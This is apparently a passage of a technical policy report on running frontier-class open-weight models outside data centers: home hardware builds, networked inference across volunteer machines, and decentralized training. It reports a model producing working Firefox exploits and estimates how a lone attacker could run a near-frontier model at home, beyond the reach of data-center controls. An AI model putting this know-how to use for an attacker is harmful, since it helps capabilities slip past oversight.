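The lag may be getting shorter, but the table is too rough to prove it. In the second row, Epoch's margin of error for the small model runs from 141 to 151, wide enough to change the lag by many months. The third row uses GPT-5 at a setting below its best. The distances also jump whenever a company releases a new model. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) records that GPT-5.5 had reached 60 by April 30, so Qwen3.5 27B went from 15 points behind to 18 in less than three weeks.

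The "consumer hardware" these models need also has more memory than a typical PC. Qwen3.5 27B takes 17 to 20 GB at 4 bits, so it won't run on a typical PC with 16 GB, as Engadget notes. But many compressed versions of Qwen3.8 27B fit in 32 GB or less, according to Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating*, and plenty of gaming PCs have that much.

### The densing law

Researchers at Tsinghua University tried to express this kind of progress as a law in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). The paper defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number the model has. A model that does as well as a reference model twice its size has a density of 2. Across 29 open-weight base models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026), which builds on the idea.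 At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a fixed score falls to about a twelfth in a year.

The law gives very different dates for K3 depending on whether one counts total or active parameters. K3 has 2.78 trillion total parameters, 93 times as many as a 30-billion-parameter model. Closing that gap takes 6.5 doublings, or 22 months, so a model that matches K3's July 2026 level would run on a gaming GPU in about May 2028. Counting only the 104 billion active parameters gives less than two doublings and a date around January 2027. Qwen3.8 27B already scores close enough to much larger models on one index that the earlier date looks possible for the abilities that index measures.

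The law fails for factual recall, which *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found had barely improved over time at a given model size. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability accurately, so it has to rely on widely used benchmarks. It predicts that the trend will continue for a considerable time, but a fit to past models does not explain why it should.

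### When the frontier moves as well

Even if the densing law held perfectly, it would describe only how quickly a fixed level of ability reaches smaller hardware, and the best models improve in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a small model that stayed ten months behind would stay about 12 points behind, the same gap that the ECI figures showed in February. The gap would close only if the lag shrank to zero or progress at the frontier stopped.

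If a certain level of ability is dangerous in itself, for example because it lets an amateur carry out a particular attack, controlling data centers delays its spread to home computers by perhaps a year. During that delay, defenders can use a frontier model to find and fix weaknesses before people with home computers have a model that can exploit them. If the danger lies instead in having the strongest model of the day, small models are of little concern, because a gaming GPU has never been able to run that model.

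### Are small models tuned to the tests?

All these lags are measured with benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than large ones to have been optimised for specific tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A developer can optimise for a test without cheating, by training a model on many problems similar to those in well-known benchmarks. The model then does better on the test than on the work the test is supposed to represent.

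Comparisons between open-weight and closed models give some idea of the extent of the problem, although they cover open models of any size. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were on average three months behind on the ECI, and updated this to four months in May 2026. Less common tests show longer lags. Epoch put the lag at about seven months on its own test of reasoning about photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, which developers are unlikely to have trained for, and at six to seven months in cybersecurity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across five domains.

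The difference could come from tuning or from real differences between fields, for instance if closed companies put more effort into cybersecurity. If small models are affected to the same degree, their real lag would be one to two years instead of 6 to 12 months. This would give governments more time, but it wouldn't stop the spread.

There is also evidence that open-weight models have made real progress. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, their lag shrank from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working one-click exploits for six releases, before users had received the updates. Tuning a model to benchmarks would not make its exploits work on a real browser. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000.

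However, GLM-5.3 is a large model. If it is about as large as GLM-5.2, it takes up 400 GB at 4.25 bits per weight, more than twelve times the memory of an RTX 5090. Anyone who wants that ability at home today needs a computer that can hold a very large model.

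## Trials of very large models on a single computer

Hobbyists have run models that take up hundreds of gigabytes on gaming GPUs, which have 12 to 32 GB of memory. This works because most of these models are mixtures of experts, and the experts can stay in slower, cheaper memory until the router selects them for a token.

### Moving experts between GPU, memory and disk

A home computer can keep weights in GPU memory, in ordinary memory (RAM) or on a solid-state drive (SSD), listed here from fastest and smallest to slowest and largest. The software puts the weights that every token uses, such as the attention layers and the router, in the fastest memory. It fills the remaining fast memory with the experts the model has used most. A "miss" happens when the router picks an expert that isn't there, and the computer has to fetch it from somewhere slower.

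When Kimi K3 is stored at 3 bits per weight, the computer must load 12 megabytes for each expert that isn't already in memory. Each token needs 1,472 experts (16 in each of 92 layers).

| Where the experts are | Reading speed | Time for one expert | Time for all 1,472 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM of an ordinary PC | 100 GB/s | 0.12 milliseconds | 0.2 seconds |
| SSD of a recent MacBook Pro | 12.8 GB/s | 1 millisecond | 1.4 seconds |
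| Slower SSD | 3 GB/s | 4 milliseconds | 6 seconds |

Sleeping Robots' *Running a 744B Model on Strix Halo with Colibri* reports the last speed, measured on the blogger's own drive. Even with 100 GB of RAM set aside for the 744-billion-parameter model, cache misses limited it to roughly 0.5 to 1 token a second.

Fast memory saves the most time when a model keeps using the same experts. Conffab's *Democratizing Frontier LLMs* describes a demonstration in which a 30-billion-parameter model ran on an RTX 5070 with 53% of its weights on SSDs. It started at 7 tokens a second and reached 21 as the experts it was using accumulated in memory. K3 is a harder case because it has so many experts. The developers of WASTE, a program that streams K3's experts from disk, reported in a Hugging Face discussion that with 17 GB set aside for experts, only 6.7% of the experts K3 needed during the first ten steps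 were already in memory.

### Checking several guesses in one pass

Speculative decoding, in which the large model checks a small draft model's guesses, can make up for some of the lost speed. The software keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, puts the large model's own token in its place and discards the rest. A poor draft model therefore costs time but shouldn't make the answer worse. If each guess has the same independent chance *a* of being right, a pass with *k* guesses yields this many tokens on average:

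tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With five guesses, each pass of the large model yields an average of 3.7 tokens if 80% of the guesses are right and 2.0 if half are. The actual speed-up is smaller because drafting and checking also take time.

Speculative decoding helps home computers less reliably than it helped the data-center server on which vLLM roughly tripled K3's speed. Daily News' *Running large DeepSeek models locally with RTX 5090 and AMD EPYC* reports that one user ran a large DeepSeek model at about 24 tokens a second on an AMD EPYC server processor and an RTX 5090, and that the model slowed down when he turned speculative decoding on.

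If the experts are read from disk, even perfect guesses have a limited effect. WASTE's developers found that processing 16 prompt tokens together cut disk reads by a factor of 2.35. The tokens of a prompt are available in advance, so this is equivalent to 16 correct guesses in a row. Real guesses would save less, since the computer would also read experts for the wrong guesses.

### From a 12 GB graphics card to Kimi K3

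In May 2026, a Reddit user called APFrisco ran Kimi K2.5, K3's one-trillion-parameter predecessor, at about 4 tokens a second on a workstation with a single RTX 3060, a modest gaming card with 12 GB of memory. As Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks used to run 1-trillion-parameter* explains, the experts were in 768 GB of Optane, a type of Intel memory that is faster than an SSD but two or three times slower than RAM. Another 192 GB of RAM held the most frequently used data. The model was probably at 4 bits, since *1T MoE Kimi-K2.5 CPU Inference* gives sizes equivalent to 560 to 620 GB for 4-bit versions. APFrisco bought the Optane second-hand for much less than the same amount of RAM would have cost, but few people can copy the build because it depends on leftover stock of a discontinued product.

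Others have used ordinary laptops and left most of the model on the SSD. Willison (2026) collected several of these trials in March, including one that ran K2.5 at about 1.7 tokens a second on an Apple M4 Max with 128 GB of memory. A 397-billion-parameter Qwen model ran on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second.

DwarfStar instead compresses the model until it fits in memory. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, wrote it for the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash. With DeepSeek's own 4-bit experts, the model file is about 156 GB, too large for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. DwarfStar stores the experts in roughly 2 bits and leaves the rest of the model at higher precision, so 96 GB of memory is enough. On a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max processor and 128 GB, V4 Flash generates 39 tokens a second after a short prompt, according to the project's guide, *DwarfStar*. Apple's processors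 suit this work because the GPU can use all of the computer's memory. DwarfStar also runs the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro at 2 bits on a 512 GB Mac Studio, at 9.6 tokens a second.

The highest claimed speed is 50 to 90 tokens a second, for Strata running Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a 12 GB RTX 5070. Hackaday reports this from the project's own figures. The model has 125 billion parameters, but only 6 billion are active for each token. A separate lookup table of 51 billion parameters covers common sequences of two or three tokens. The table can stay on the SSD because each token needs only about 2.7 kilobytes from it, according to Sleeping Robots' *Running Qwen 3.8 Flash Next on Strix Halo*.

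Strata's claim is plausible on a well-equipped PC. Six billion weights at 4.25 bits take up 3.2 GB, which ordinary RAM can deliver about 31 times a second. Keeping the most-used experts on the GPU could raise that considerably, as could speculative decoding, which Strata also uses. But the whole 125-billion-parameter model takes up 66 GB at that precision. A PC with only 32 GB of RAM, Strata's minimum, would need a far more compressed version or would have to fetch experts from the SSD, and might not reach these speeds.

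People have also run K3 at home. WASTE rounds K3's experts to 3 bits, producing a file of about 1,050 GB, and runs the model at 0.32 to 0.34 tokens a second on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. Reading from the SSD takes more than half of the running time. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* reports that a user with 768 GB of RAM and two RTX 5090s got about 4 tokens a second from a 2-bit version. The speed rose during the run. If this version averaged 2.8 bits per weight, as the "2-bit" Qwen build did, it took up about 970 GB and the machine had to keep part of it on disk, which would explain the slow start.

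Expensive hardware can still be slow. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* describes a workstation with 512 GB of RAM and two RTX 6000s that ran at only 0.23 tokens a second, slower than the MacBook. Its owner was using an unfinished K3 version of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models at home, while WASTE's developers had built their program around reading from disk.

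| Model | Active parameters | Computer | Bits per expert weight | Tokens per second | Time to write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 6 billion | PC with a 12 GB RTX 5070 | varies | 50–90 (claimed) | 3–6 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 billion | 128 GB MacBook Pro | 2 | 28–39 | 7–10 hours |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 512 GB Mac Studio | 2 | 9.6 | 29 hours |
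| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 768 GB of Optane, RTX 3060 | probably 4 | 4 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 128 GB M4 Max | not given | 1.7 | 6.8 days |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 768 GB of RAM, two RTX 5090s | 2 | 4 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 64 GB MacBook Pro | 3 | 0.33 | 35 days |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 512 GB of RAM, two RTX 6000s | not given | 0.23 | 50 days |

The fast trials used models with few active parameters, so their speeds of 50 to 90 tokens a second are weak evidence of how fast a model of K3's class would run. Still, the K3 trials show that one person can keep a working copy of K3 outside a data center, even if the reported speeds are wrong by a factor of two.

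The machines cost thousands of dollars rather than millions. Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* put the price of a top Mac Studio at about $10,000 in December 2025. The K3 machine's 768 GB of memory would cost about $10,400 at the price Engadget quotes, $434 for 32 GB, and its two GPUs perhaps another $5,000. Second-hand parts are cheaper. *local-llm*, a hobbyist's guide, prices a base system with an older server processor and used memory at $5,600, but puts the cost of running something close to Anthropic's Opus models at $40,000.

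### How long an agent would take

At 4 tokens a second, a million tokens take 2.9 days. vLLM's engineers describe agent workloads of "hundreds of thousands to one million tokens", but that count includes the files, instructions and tool results the model reads as well as the text it writes. Reading is faster than writing, so the two have to be timed separately.

Suppose an agent reads 900,000 tokens and writes 100,000. The home machine with two RTX 5090s read K3's prompts at 50 to 70 tokens a second, so the reading would take about 4 hours and the writing 7. At about 11 hours in total, the task could run overnight. V4 Flash on the MacBook Pro would take about an hour and a half, based on the speeds in DwarfStar's guide for a 65,000-token text.

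Both estimates are optimistic because they assume that the speeds don't fall as the text gets much longer and that the computer keeps its KV cache between steps. Without the cache, it would have to reread the whole history each time a tool returned a result. A task with 100 steps and an average history of 500,000 tokens would then require reading 50 million tokens, which would take the K3 machine almost ten days.

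Engadget concludes that running anything close to the frontier is "a job for a data center". That is true for a programmer who wants to work alongside an agent all day, or a company that needs a hundred attempts at a problem by evening. But a lone attacker who can wait until morning may not need a data center, if the compressed model is still good enough.

### Quality, long texts and several users

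The trials provide little evidence about output quality. WASTE's developers report that rounding K3's experts to 3 bits changes the weights by 19.4% on average. They also report that their program's output matches a reference calculation almost exactly, but the reference presumably used the same rounded weights, since changes that large would very likely alter the output. The match shows that the program does its arithmetic correctly, but not whether 3-bit K3 solves problems as well as the original.

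There is better evidence that DwarfStar's 2-bit models are useful. According to the guide, they have been verified, call tools reliably and work with coding agents. Soon after the first release, antirez wrote that he was using a local model for the first time for serious work he would normally give to Claude or GPT. He is an experienced programmer, but he was judging his own project, and the same post lists "quality benchmarks" among the things still to do. Small reasoning models did badly at 2 bits in the experiments described earlier. DwarfStar's models may well do better, because they are much larger and only their experts are at 2 bits, but a side-by-side test with the original is needed to show by how much.

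Long texts slow these machines down. With 65,000 tokens of context, V4 Flash slows from 39 tokens a second to 28 on the MacBook Pro. On Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small $3,999 desktop computer with 128 GB of memory, it slows from 18 to 14. Many of the other reports give a single speed without stating how long the text was, and hobbyists tend to test with short prompts.

Serving several users at once can make a home computer slower overall. *Optimizing DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a single NVIDIA GB10/GX10 with DSpark speculative decoding*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, reports a test of V4 Flash with 128,000-token texts on a machine with the same chip as the DGX Spark. One conversation ran at 12.9 tokens a second, while three together ran at 10.1 in total. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, total speed rose with more users. Another forum post, *(MiaAI_lab) New Qwen3.8-Flash-Next NVFP4 recipe for 1× DGX Spark*,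 reports 37 tokens a second for one user and up to 86 in total for four. But Nvidia claims over 16,000 tokens a second per GPU for the same model in a data-center rack, nearly 200 times the four-user total.

Most of these speeds come from the people who built the machine or wrote the software. A user in the WASTE discussion posted a long "independent code audit" that found the program legitimate, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B had written the audit after reading the code, and the audit's speed figures came from the developers. Hackaday's reviewer installed Strata after some trouble with compilers and found it better at code than at facts about Hackaday's founder and writers, but the review gives only the project's numbers for speed. The best outside check is on different hardware. Sleeping Robots' *EngramHalo.cpp* reports 20 tokens a second from the same Qwen model on an AMD Strix Halo, a processor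 that shares its memory with its GPU, and later 38 with specially tuned software.

Secondhand reports of the results also contain errors. Geeky Gadgets reported that DwarfStar runs a 1.6-trillion-parameter model at 11 tokens a second "on a standard laptop". DwarfStar's guide gives 11.5 tokens a second for that model on two Mac Studios with 512 GB each. A post collected in Backlist's *SSD Streamed Dwarf Start by* (2026) gives an expected speed of about 4 tokens a second on a 128 GB MacBook.

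## Trials of one model shared among machines over a network

Someone whose computer is too small for a model can divide the model's layers among several machines, usually in a pipeline. The last machine produces a token and sends it back to the first, which then starts on the next token.

### The cost of a trip

For each token, the machines pass along only a small result, a list of numbers whose length is called the model's width. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168, so at 2 bytes per number the list is about 14 kilobytes. A connection of 100 megabits a second (Mbps) sends that in about 1 millisecond.

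A message also takes time to travel, roughly 50 milliseconds between Europe and North America, however short it is. If ten machines share a model and each hop takes 50 milliseconds, the hops take half a second per token, while sending the data adds only 11 milliseconds. Ten times the bandwidth would therefore save about 10 milliseconds per token. Because tokens are generated one after another, a single user gets at most two per second.

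More users can share the machines without slowing each other down much. Suppose each of the ten machines needs 10 milliseconds for its layers. One token then takes 600 milliseconds, and each machine is idle for 590 of them. It could process other users' requests in that time, so up to 60 requests could circulate at once. Total output would rise from 1.7 tokens a second to 100, and each user would still get 1.7.

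With many requests, the amount of data starts to matter too. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, put both effects into one formula:

time per hop = delay + (requests × bytes per request) ÷ bandwidth

In one trial, LLaMA-30B, an older Meta model, ran on three RTX 5090s in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, processing requests in batches of 32. Each transfer between machines carried 416 kilobytes, which takes about 44 milliseconds to send over the slower of the two links. The network took up 57% of the total time, compared with 18% when the same software ran in a data center.

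### Trials across the internet

The best-known early system is Petals, first described in *Petals* (2022). Volunteers offered their GPUs, each of which held some of the model's layers. The user's computer kept only the small part of the model that converts tokens to numbers and back, and it looked for the fastest chain of volunteers' GPUs to run the rest.

*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) describes the main trial, which used BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. The model ran on 14 personal and university servers across Europe and North America, with connections of 100 to 1,000 Mbps. One user got 0.83 tokens a second.

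Controlled tests confirm that delay matters more than bandwidth for a single user. On three A100s, cutting the bandwidth from 1,000 to 100 Mbps lowered the speed only from 1.71 to 1.66 tokens a second. Raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds then lowered it to 1.23. Each token took 0.21 seconds longer, almost exactly the time needed for four 50-millisecond trips: one to the first server, two between servers and one back to the user.

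Sharing worked well as long as the delay was short. When ten users shared ten RTX 3090s, each got 1.17 tokens a second, compared with 1.65 for one user alone, so total output rose sevenfold. With a 100-millisecond round trip and 100 Mbps, each got only 0.34. The longer delay added 2 seconds per token, although eleven trips across the network should take about half a second, so real systems can be much slower than the simple calculation suggests.

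Borzunov and colleagues also compared Petals with a single GPU that fetches BLOOM's weights from ordinary memory, which could generate at most 0.18 tokens a second. The comparison favored sharing because BLOOM uses all its weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of theirs, which makes a single machine more competitive. Kimi K2.5, for example, is almost six times as large as BLOOM but ran at about 4 tokens a second on APFrisco's single workstation.

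More recent systems have mostly raised total output. Chen and colleagues built BloomBee on top of Petals, adding lossless compression and the ability to split a batch so that the machines can compute on one part while sending another. On three RTX 5090s with links artificially slowed to 20 Mbps, BloomBee generated 67 tokens a second across 32 requests, 1.76 times as many as Petals. Each request still got only about two tokens a second, and Chen and colleagues recommend the system for jobs that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents.

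In another BloomBee test at 20 Mbps, moving the KV cache to ordinary memory let the model fit on two GPUs instead of three. Total output rose by 22% despite a third less computing power, because the data made one fewer network hop.

Parallax, a system from the company Gradient, also tries to use as few machines as possible per copy of the model. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested it with Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s. The machines were in data centers, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds between them, although the abstract mentions "real volunteer nodes". Under heavy load, Parallax completed 0.40 requests a second, compared with 0.11 for HexGen, an earlier system.

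It is unclear how fast Parallax runs for a single user. The paper gives an average latency of 37.6 milliseconds and describes latency as the time to complete a request, but a model of this size can't write a whole answer that fast. The number might be the time per token, which would mean about 27 tokens a second, or the correct unit might be seconds.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, measured about 2.8 tokens a second from an ordinary pipeline over three distant sites. Their company, Spheroid Labs, proposes a different kind of model, which refines a whole passage in each trip through the network instead of writing one token per trip. A version with 51 billion parameters produced 24 tokens a second, but its weights were random, so the output was meaningless and the test does not show how well such a model would write.

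### Trials on a desk or in a home

Delays are much shorter within one building. *Prima.cpp* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) connected a Mac, a laptop, a desktop and a phone over Wi-Fi, with delays of 3 to 7 milliseconds between devices. The devices had 37 gigabytes of free memory in total, slightly too little for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 4 bits, so part of the model stayed on disk. The system passes each token around the devices several times. Each device handles only a few layers per round and loads its next layers from disk while the others compute.

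The model generated a token every 674 milliseconds, or 1.5 tokens a second (2.3 with speculative decoding). The desktop alone took 10 seconds per token. One trip around the four devices takes at most 28 milliseconds, so Wi-Fi probably accounted for only a small part of the 674 milliseconds.

Wi-Fi is far too slow for tensor parallelism, which requires machines to exchange data within every layer of the model. Li and colleagues timed one such exchange in the program dllama at about 150 milliseconds. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs 160 exchanges per token, so the exchanges take about 24 seconds for each token.

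Short cables make tensor parallelism practical. In December 2025, Geerling tested exo, an open-source program for linking computers, on four Mac Studios lent by Apple. The machines had a total of 1.5 terabytes of memory and cost just under $40,000 together. A new feature of Apple's system software cut the delay over the Thunderbolt 5 cables between them from 300 microseconds to under 50. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that this kind of connection raised the speed of Kimi K2 on linked Macs from 5 tokens a second to 25.

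AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost* reports that the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking ran at 28.3 tokens a second on all four of Geerling's Macs. DeepSeek V3.1 ran at 21.1 tokens a second on one Mac and 32.5 on four, so quadrupling the hardware raised the speed by about half. The cluster also crashed repeatedly, though Geerling was using prerelease software. By February 2026, a Romanian medical university's *Project Report* (UMFT, 2026) described a stable exo cluster of four Macs.

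Four Mac Studios have run Kimi K3 at its original precision. The software company MindStudio describes a test in which the machines generated 14.7 tokens a second and processed prompts at 238 tokens a second. Each machine had 512 gigabytes of memory and cost about $16,000, for a total of about $64,000. They took about four hours to build a web application, compared with 15 minutes for a cloud service using closed models.

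This is a single test on a vendor's blog, but the speed is plausible. Four machines, each reading about 800 gigabytes a second, could reach at most 23 tokens a second with K3 if they all read at the same time. In a pipeline, the limit would be the 5.8 tokens a second calculated earlier. MindStudio says the cluster used tensor parallelism, which is consistent with the reported speed.

| System | Model | Machines | Connection | Tokens per second for one answer |
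|---|---|---|---|---|
| exo | DeepSeek V3.1, 671 billion | 4 Mac Studios | Thunderbolt 5 | 32.5 |
| exo | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion | 4 Mac Studios | Thunderbolt 5 | 28.3 |
| Apple's MLX software | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 4 Mac Studios | Thunderbolt 5 | 14.7 |
| prima.cpp | Llama, 70 billion | Mac, laptop, desktop, phone | Wi-Fi | 1.5 |
| Petals | BLOOM, 176 billion | 14 servers on two continents | Internet, 100–1,000 Mbps | 0.8 |
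| BloomBee | LLaMA, 30 billion | 3 RTX 5090s | Simulated, 20 Mbps | 2.1 (67 in total) |
| Spheroid Labs' ordinary pipeline | Test model with random weights | 3 data-center GPUs at distant sites | Internet | 2.8 |

None of the internet trials in the table used a model anywhere near K3's size, but a rough calculation suggests that K3 would take 4.7 seconds per token if shared among gaming PCs. At its released precision, one layer takes up about 17 gigabytes, so an RTX 5090, with 32 gigabytes, can hold only one. The 93 layers would need 93 PCs, with a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop. That is slower than the MacBook that read K3 from its own disk at 3 seconds per token, and far slower than the home machine with 768 gigabytes of memory.

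The PCs could do better if they were close together, or if they stored the experts at 3 bits per weight and held two layers each. They could also serve many people at once, which the MacBook can't. But using 92 strangers' computers has little benefit for a person who wants one private answer.

### Machines that leave

A volunteer can switch off a computer at any moment, which erases its part of the KV cache. The other machines can't continue without that part.

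Restarting from the beginning after a failed transfer works only for short texts. Borzunov and colleagues divided a small version of BLOOM into four stages and made transfers between them fail at random. Generating 1,024 tokens takes about 4,100 transfers, so if one in a thousand fails, the chance of finishing without a failure is about 1 in 60. With restarts, the average speed fell from 15.5 tokens a second to 0.48.

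Petals solves this by having the user's computer keep a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. When a server disappears, the user's computer sends the copy to another server with the same layers, which rebuilds the lost cache. At the same failure rate, this method generated 7.8 tokens a second. Without failures, it generated 10.7 tokens a second, which was slower than the ordinary method.

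Recovery takes longer for the long texts that agents work with. For a 128,000-token text, the copy for a single stage is 1.8 gigabytes, assuming a width of 7,168 and 2 bytes per number. Sending it at 100 Mbps takes about two and a half minutes, and the new server then has to process all of it.

The network also needs a spare copy of every layer. In a simulation of 206 servers that came and went in a daily cycle, Borzunov and colleagues found that servers choosing their layers at random usually could not form a complete chain. When servers regularly checked which layers were scarce and switched to them, total output mostly stayed within 10% to 15% of the best possible.

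Tong and colleagues report that Parallax can recalculate how to divide a model among 256 GPUs in under 10 milliseconds. But any machine that doesn't already have its new weights on disk must download them, which takes 23 minutes for one 17-gigabyte layer of K3 at 100 Mbps.

### Uneven machines

In a pipeline, the slowest machine delays every token. In tests by Li and colleagues, exo divided the layers according to memory, which can give a lot of work to a machine with plenty of memory but a weak processor. An 8-billion-parameter model took 263 milliseconds per token with exo and 15 with prima.cpp, which ran the whole model on the desktop alone. BloomBee can also leave out machines with slow connections.

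Different machines can also do different jobs. EXO Labs, which develops exo, used an Nvidia DGX Spark to read the prompt and a Mac Studio to write the answer, because the Spark has more computing power and the Mac has more memory bandwidth. Willison reports in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* that the pair ran an 8-billion-parameter model 2.8 times as fast. This is useful for someone who owns both machines, but it doesn't remove the delay between distant ones.

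### Trusting strangers' machines

A server could return false results, either to manipulate the answer or to collect a reward without doing the work. One dishonest server is enough to spoil an answer. If 5% of servers are dishonest and a chain uses ten chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the ten is dishonest is 40%.

Borzunov and colleagues propose that trusted machines send test requests that look like ordinary ones, and ban servers that answer wrongly. A server could still return wrong answers for a while before it was caught. Users could also send the same request through separate chains of servers and compare the results, but that at least doubles the computing power needed. Small differences between the results would be hard to judge, since different chips can round arithmetic slightly differently. Borzunov and colleagues present both methods as future extensions of Petals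 and don't test them.

Borzunov and colleagues warn that sharing a model can compromise users' privacy, because servers that hold its first layers may be able to reconstruct a user's text from the numbers they receive. They advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust or to set up a private network. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which divides the model between the user's trusted device and one untrusted server.

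Running a model on four linked Macs keeps the owner's text private, but on a volunteer network several strangers handle the user's text instead of one company. People who want to avoid a company's rules may accept that.

### Phones and home computers for hire

Several companies now pay people to lend their devices. In *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?*, Acurast co-founder Alessandro De Carli told Comben that the company has enrolled more than 335,000 phones, of which about 40,000 are fully active on an average day. He claims that the active phones match the computing capacity of about 2,340 high-end servers.

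That comparison leaves out memory. The phone in the prima.cpp trial, a Huawei Mate 40 Pro, had about 2 gigabytes free. If all 40,000 phones had that much, they could in theory hold about 50 copies of K3. But each copy would need about 765 phones, with each layer split across at least nine of them.

Even if the nine worked at the same time, each layer would need one hop to distribute the work and another to collect the results. At 50 milliseconds per hop, a token would take more than 9 seconds, and 10,000 tokens would take over a day. If each phone had a 1-in-1,000 chance of dropping out in any given hour, at least one of the 765 probably would. Newer phones have more memory, which would reduce these numbers, but not enough to make the arrangement practical.

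Phones are better suited to small, separate jobs. The 3.9-gigabyte version of Bonsai fits on a recent iPhone, so a network could give each phone its own copy and its own requests, and the phones wouldn't need to exchange data while generating text. De Carli also lists web scraping and cybersecurity among Acurast's uses. Such a network could produce a lot of text from small models, but adding phones wouldn't make the models more capable.

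Acurast's 335,000 enrolled phones are weak evidence of customer demand. Comben reports that their owners compete for newly issued tokens of Acurast's cryptocurrency instead of receiving payments from customers, so the enrolment mainly shows that the rewards attract owners. Markus Levin, co-founder of XYO, another decentralised network, thinks such networks may be better suited to collecting real-world data than to running models, though his company has an interest in that view.

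Gaming PCs have more memory than phones, but the promised income is small. Far Labs, whose platform had a waiting list but had not yet launched, estimates earnings of $4.41 a month, according to El Español's *Alquilar tu ordenador para el desarrollo de la IA*. Gradient, the company behind Parallax, is in the same business and employs most of the people who wrote the Parallax paper. These companies promise to protect customers' data, but El Español notes that sensitive business work may be confined to controlled hardware.

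The companies also bring back some central control. They enrol the devices and organise the rewards, so a government could probably disrupt a network by giving orders to the company that runs it. Petals would be harder to stop that way, because its servers find each other through a directory that the participants share.

Some of the planned services would still depend on data centers. Phase, another phone network, is developing a router that would send simpler requests to models on phones and pass others to providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

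## Training runs in which every site holds the whole model

Machines that share a finished model send each other one short list of numbers per token. Training produces far more traffic. In ordinary data parallelism, each site computes a gradient from its share of a batch of text. The gradient contains one number for every weight, giving the direction and size of that weight's next adjustment. The sites average their gradients after each batch so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.

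A calculation in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how badly this would work over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits a second (Mbps):

1. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits each, one gradient is about 21 trillion bits, and each site has to send one and receive one.
2. At 60 Mbps, this takes about 8 days.
3. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
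4. At 8 days each, 235,000 exchanges take about 5,000 years.

A model would need fewer than about 600 million weights to keep each exchange under ten minutes on the same connection. Sites training a larger model over the internet have to exchange updates less often or send much less each time.

### Fewer exchanges

Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It lets the sites train separately for a while and combines their progress afterwards:

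1. All sites start from the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, called local or inner steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared ones. The result is a list of differences, one per weight.
4. The sites exchange these lists and average them.
5. They use the average to update the shared weights (the outer update), and the next round begins.

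The outer update also includes momentum, a fading memory of earlier rounds that keeps the weights moving in a direction that has proved consistent. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, write it as follows:

momentum = β × previous momentum + average difference

new weights = old weights − α × (average difference + β × momentum)

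The constant β sets how slowly the memory fades, and α sets the size of the step.

For example, suppose a single weight has a shared value of 1.00, β is 0.5 and α is 1. Local steps move the weight to 0.90 at site A and 0.94 at site B. The differences from the shared value are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. In the first round, the momentum is also 0.08, so the step is 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.12 and the new shared value is 0.88. If the average difference in the next round is only 0.03, the momentum is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.07 and the step is 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.065, about twice the average difference.

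Momentum improves DiLoCo's results. Sarfi and colleagues trained models of 512 million parameters on eight simulated sites, with an exchange every 15 steps. DiLoCo reached a loss (the average error in predicting the next token) of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Even with momentum, it did worse than ordinary data parallelism, which reached 2.69.

DiLoCo's original experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. Using 500 local steps would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek-V3 example to about ten.

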